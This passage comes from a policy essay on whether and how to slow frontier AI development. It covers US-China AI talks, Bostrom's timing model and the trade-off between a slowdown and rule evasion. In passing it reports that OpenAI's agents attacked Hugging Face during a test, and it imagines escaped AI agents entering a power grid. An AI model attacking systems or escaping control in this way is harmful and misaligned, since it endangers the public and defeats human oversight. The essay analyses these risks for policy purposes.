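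Trump explained the limits of the arrangement on the day Xi left. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

The two presidents met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced its restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule. So Bessent's department was tightening the chip controls while he was responsible for the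 AI dialogue.

Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated his call for human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump also opposes what he calls globalist regulation, so he may have in mind rules run by the two governments rather than by an international body. He hasn't said what the rules would be.

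The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions autonomously. He considered this one of the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

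The promise is vague, even as Bessent described it. He didn't define a "major" action, and an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds has arguably taken part in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that to other weapons would be an advance if both governments wrote it down.

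However, the agreement would not slow frontier development. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition, that the United States must stay ahead, and that American labs at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Why analysts call it confidence-building

War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they place no limit on either country's AI and provide no means of verification or enforcement. Arms control limits what states may have or do, while confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive towards each other, so that neither starts a war by mistake.

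The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In October 2016 Barack Obama used its successor to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But a voluntary measure is easy to abandon. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia stopped giving other European countries information about its forces under an agreement called the Vienna Document.

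An AI channel could be useful in the same way. If escaped American AI agents got into the control system of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate unless Washington called to explain. War on the Rocks says that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

The channel would do almost nothing about evasion, because a government running a covert project would not mention it. But it might lead to a stricter agreement. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, and the next day they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. But they had been negotiating those limits for more than two years, and each could count much of the other's arsenal by satellite. War on the Rocks doubts that AI is ready for such limits, since cheating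 would be hard to detect and governments don't yet know what military advantage they would be giving up.

### What China wants

China's government supports safety rules in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for keeping them under human control. It also supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. That is close to the third demand in the Call for Control, which China hasn't signed.

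The Initiative also explains much of China's resistance to limits. It gives all countries an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", meaning mainly American export controls. China's current five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A worldwide slowdown would be unattractive to China even if its terms looked fair, because the United States would keep its lead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect more restrictions from Washington and think these restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

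Meanwhile, China is building its own group of partners. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. At Shanghai's annual AI conference a year later, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. These countries mainly want access to AI, which China offers. That offer might later help bring them into an agreement, much as the Multilateral Fund helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol on ozone, but for now it spreads AI without placing limits on anyone.

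The leading country refuses to stop because it is ahead, and the country behind it doesn't want to be kept in second place. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar problem in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected controls that would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs.

### Public opinion

Americans seem more willing than their government to slow AI development. In a Gallup poll of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,400 American adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

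Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, so opinion may have changed since. They were also about American rules, and neither question mentioned China or a treaty. People who want safety rules even if the rules slow development might change their minds if told that a rival would then catch up, as Trump argues. Still, the polls suggest that fear of voters isn't what keeps American politicians from regulating AI.

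### How far governments have gone

Incident reporting has the widest support. The signatories of the Call for Control want it, the Paris signatories promised it, and the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about some incidents. But all three arrangements are voluntary. Common testing standards have the next widest support. The Paris Call is the clearest commitment to them, but neither of the two main AI powers has signed it.

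Governments largely did not support rules that would let others stop a developer. None of the international texts of 2026 would let a regulator refuse a licence, and none sets a cap or requires a halt. The main exception is the EU's power to take a model off the market, which comes from a law adopted in 2024.

Governments are willing to restrict AI in some cases. The United States ordered Anthropic to shut foreigners out of its best models and is restricting China's access to chips, even at a cost to Nvidia. It accepts strong rules that limit a rival's access but refuses those that would slow American developers. An agreement on pacing would need both the United States and China to accept limits at home, and neither has yet offered any. They might do so after a worse incident than those of 2026, just as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, but such an incident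 might also make them more suspicious of each other.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the AI talks might not survive a new trade war. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham intends to put AI at the centre of the group's discussions. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, which are all absent from the Call for Control. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he considered globalist.

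Switzerland will host the next world AI summit in Geneva in 2027. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first brought together all 193 member states in July 2026. It will continue in New York in 2027. Neither meeting can bind a government that disagrees, but they could settle smaller questions, such as which incidents countries should report and how quickly. The channel between Washington and Beijing can't work properly until those questions are answered.

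## Rapid development or stronger controls: what each would cost

Even a rule that every frontier developer obeyed would delay whatever good the technology brings. The largest possible benefit is medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and that about 170,000 people die every day without it. Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to spread concern about superintelligence, so he isn't overlooking the danger.

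He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so later. Bostrom counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence went well, it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

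(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same sum with 60 in place of 1,400 would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened now, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate today and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

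p(m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, to match the life expectancies above. Suppose the risk p starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. Waiting stops being worthwhile once p falls to 18.6%, after about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years, and if it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

In a later version of the model, safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then test the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for some months or a few years.

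I think Bostrom's annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, since most people alive today face little risk this year. At the lower rate, the best wait in the 20% example is about 11 years instead of eight months. Medicine may also advance without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

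His model also leaves out future generations. If they count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even very long delays can be worthwhile. Bostrom warns at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to include such factors. Interests also differ among people alive today, since a sick 80-year-old has more reason to accept a risky launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Not every older person wants to hurry, though. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, aged 58, fears that the race will kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

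### More time to make AI safe

The first argument for controls is that harms from AI can cross borders. A model stolen or published in one country can help an attacker anywhere, and no government can protect its citizens if a laboratory in another country loses control of its AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear power and other industries for dangers that Scher and colleagues consider hundreds of times less likely.

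Some of the people who build frontier AI partly agree. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes Anthropic as saying in June that slowing development would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. The July letter from AI company employees, which had more than 1,200 signatures according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, a much smaller request than an immediate halt.

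Supporters of controls also say the race is a choice. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined it because he believed it would happen without him. If several developers reason this way, they keep the race going even though each might prefer that all stopped. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) adds that the two countries have somewhat different goals. Private investment drives AI in the United States, while state planning drives it in China, which leads in physical uses of AI. Still, no company can end the race by leaving it, though governments could, mostly by acting together.

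How much extra time helps depends on how quickly researchers use it to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues think researchers may need decades, which implies slow safety progress (a small r in Bostrom's model). In that model, slow progress is usually a reason to launch early, since waiting brings little safety. The exception is when the initial risk is so high that it is best never to launch. Scher and colleagues' view is close to that exception, because they think AI built with current methods would very probably escape control.

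### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides exaggerate how unusual AI is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, with people staying in control. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They reject non-proliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI.

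The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses computer security as an example. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Software companies ran the same tools on their own products and fixed the flaws. In biology, governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

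Non-proliferation, by contrast, would delay the spread of the most advanced capabilities by only a few months, because models with public weights are that close behind the best ones. It would also fail suddenly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to respond to each failure by demanding more power, from licences for new models to limits on where researchers may travel.

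This seems right for misuse of abilities that will soon be public anyway, but less convincing for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to do minor jobs well before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a dangerous system would fail early. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had given them a job. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, because it takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. A restriction that delayed a system by six months could at least give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, an argument Narayanan and Kapoor accept for tests before release.

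Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can quantify the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out a collision after further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic loss of control may likewise turn out to have had no chance of happening, and that nobody has past cases or a precise model from which to calculate the probability. Their criticism of such percentages is fair, but governments still have to choose a policy before the evidence is complete.

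Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argues that companies learn by trial and error, and that regulation ended this learning in American nuclear power and advanced aviation. He also argues that strict controls could prevent inventions that would reduce other dangers. He prefers professional standards, informal agreements and constant communication between governments.

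The investor David Sacks similarly complained that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Trial and error also requires people to survive the errors, which they would with nearly any AI product sold today but perhaps not with superintelligence.

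### What a slowdown would do to the American lead

In testimony to Congress, Thierer said that European rules and American state laws would undercut the country's efforts to stay ahead of China. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reaches a similar conclusion for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is exceptionally dangerous, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

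Both arguments are weaker if China would slow down too. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, examined this question in December 2026, it estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

The newsletter says Chinese developers are "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. They train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. They also adopt techniques that American companies have already proven, and can buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

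The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the US government limits the inputs to AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. American companies would then lose part of their lead but probably keep the rest. One reason is that each step up in ability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up some compute falls back less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three months, so American companies that gave up half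 their compute would lose about three months of their lead.

In the second kind, companies keep developing at full speed but test each finished model for longer before releasing it. If companies held models back for an extra six months, the models Chinese companies could learn from would be about six months older. The real gap would probably stay about the same and might even grow. But the most capable models would spend longer inside the companies that built them. That would give the public more time to prepare for misuse, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a test that goes wrong.

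These results are uncertain. Nobody knows what form a slowdown would take, and estimates of distillation's value vary widely because the evidence is scarce. The seven-month gap also depends on release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead because American companies keep their best models internal for longer.

American companies have also begun to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow, but a later slowdown would take less away from Chinese companies, since they would already be learning less from American models. Programming ability is especially hard to protect, because customers see what the model does on their computers and can check the code by running it.

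News from November supports the idea that Chinese developers depend on American work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all the computing power it rents abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains its latest model's performance.

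Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the safeguards mainly delay updates to existing models, while the loss of compute would affect the large training runs behind new ones. The pressure may also speed up the switch to Chinese chips and make it harder to reverse, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

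Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months. This doesn't contradict ChinaTalk, which is mostly about an American industry that keeps moving. If the Americans stopped completely, Chinese companies could close much of the gap by copying what was already public, so six months is plausible. After that they would have nobody to follow and would probably advance more slowly than they do now. In the earlier example of a careful and a reckless developer, a modest slowdown might therefore raise the reckless developer's chance of coming first only slightly, but a pause of several years by the United States alone would raise it a great deal.

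It is also unclear how much a lost lead would matter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the winner would take everything. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month, and China's models of early 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones. But these facts are about ordinary products, so they won't reassure a government that expects superintelligence to end the competition.

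### How the controls could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. In one, governments exempt national security, so AI work moves from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight. A few officials might then control systems that nobody outside could match or examine. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if people have to rely on a few approved models, one flaw can affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

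How much monitoring a rule requires depends mainly on how much compute dangerous work needs. Inspectors could visit large data centres without learning anything about most people's lives. If better methods eventually made the same work possible on a few office computers, governments would have to monitor far more people or accept that the rule had failed. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of strong controls to say in advance where they would stop. An agreement could set such a limit by forbidding inspections of anyone with fewer than a set number of chips, even if that made some cheating impossible to detect.

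Critics also suspect that established companies want rules to keep out competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June call for a slowdown. But companies on the other side have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models with public weights, and in July its chief executive published a letter against restrictions on those models. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, according to Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

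Whom a rule would burden is a better guide to whether it is good than these motives are. OpenAI could easily afford an expensive licence, but a new company would struggle to. A cap on the largest training runs affects only companies rich enough to exceed it, so it would help smaller competitors catch up.

A rule may also outlast the danger. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge may usually be healthy enough to wait another decade, and that when it ends, others equally able to wait will have replaced them. Governments can undo such mistakes. American officials once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but the courts and later administrations reversed most of this. A worldwide agreement would be harder to reverse, since no country could lift the restrictions first and show that doing so was safe. Finke's five-year limit on a halt would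 help.

Enforcement could also lead to war if one country wrongly believed that another was cheating and attacked its data centres. But a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might also attack if there were no agreement, and it would have no inspectors to tell it that it was wrong.

### What a year's delay has to buy

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's delay is as bad as one additional percentage point of catastrophic risk. A rule delays superintelligence by a year and, if everyone obeys, cuts the risk by three points. If evasion removes half of that reduction, the rule still cuts the risk by 1.5 points, so it is worth the delay. If evasion removes more than two thirds, the rule cuts the risk by less than one point, and the world would be better off without it.

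In general, let R be the cut in risk under full obedience, C the cost of the delay and of the controls themselves, and e the share of R that evasion removes. The rule is worth having if

(1 − e)R > C

| Total cost (C) | Cut in risk if everyone obeys (R) | Share that evasion can remove before the rule stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 points | two thirds |
| 2 points | 3 points | one third |
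| 1 point | 10 points | nine tenths |
| 1 point | half a point | none, since even full obedience isn't worth the cost |

People disagree about all three numbers. If we count only people alive today and expect superintelligence to end ageing, a year's delay is as bad as about 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk at the actual death rate, or about 2.5 points at the rate Bostrom uses. Giving weight to future generations would make these figures much lower, because each point of extinction risk would matter more. Abuse of the controls would add to C. Scher and colleagues would choose a large R, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that non-proliferation might make some catastrophes more likely, which would make R negative.

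The formula also makes it harder to defend a very long halt. If each year of delay is as bad as one percentage point of risk, a 20-year halt is as bad as 20 points. It can't be worthwhile if it removes a risk of only 10%, even if nobody evades it. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that the halt might have to last decades. For a halt of 20 years, both can be true only if a year of delay is as bad as less than half a point of risk, for example because future generations count.

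Evasion could also make the rules worse than having none, if it let a reckless developer take the lead. But an evader that built a safe system would shorten the delay.

### Rules short of a halt

Some rules cause almost no delay, so C is small and they can be worthwhile even if many developers evade them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes some relatively cheap requests for the biggest companies. They would publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could.

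Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) supports preparatory measures even though its authors are unsure how dangerous automated AI research will be. They worry that without such measures, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be.

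| Rule | What it costs a developer that obeys | What evasion does |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time and some embarrassment | Hides some incidents, but the other reports are still useful |
| Common testing standards | Probably weeks before each release | Leaves some models untested or tested too gently |
| Capability trigger | Little until a model reaches it, then perhaps months | Lets the evader move ahead while the others wait |

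Evasion does the least damage to incident reporting. If five developers report a new kind of attack and a sixth conceals one, everyone can still learn from the five. Testing standards also keep some of their value, because customers and insurers can avoid models without test results. But a developer can choose easy tests or keep its most dangerous model for internal use.

A capability trigger would restrict a developer only after a model had shown a specified ability, such as carrying out a large cyberattack by itself. This fits Bostrom's advice, since the delay would come when researchers had the real system to study. Evasion would also be worst at that point, because a developer that concealed its results would continue with a system it already knew to be powerful while honest developers stopped. The trigger would also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly for the ability.

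Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could deal with such a moment by suspending large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. A short suspension limits what a cheat can gain. In three months, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about a sixteenth of the computing used for the largest known training run of 2025. A site with 100,000 could do more than 60% of it, so before extending the suspension, governments would need to be confident that no site of that size existed.
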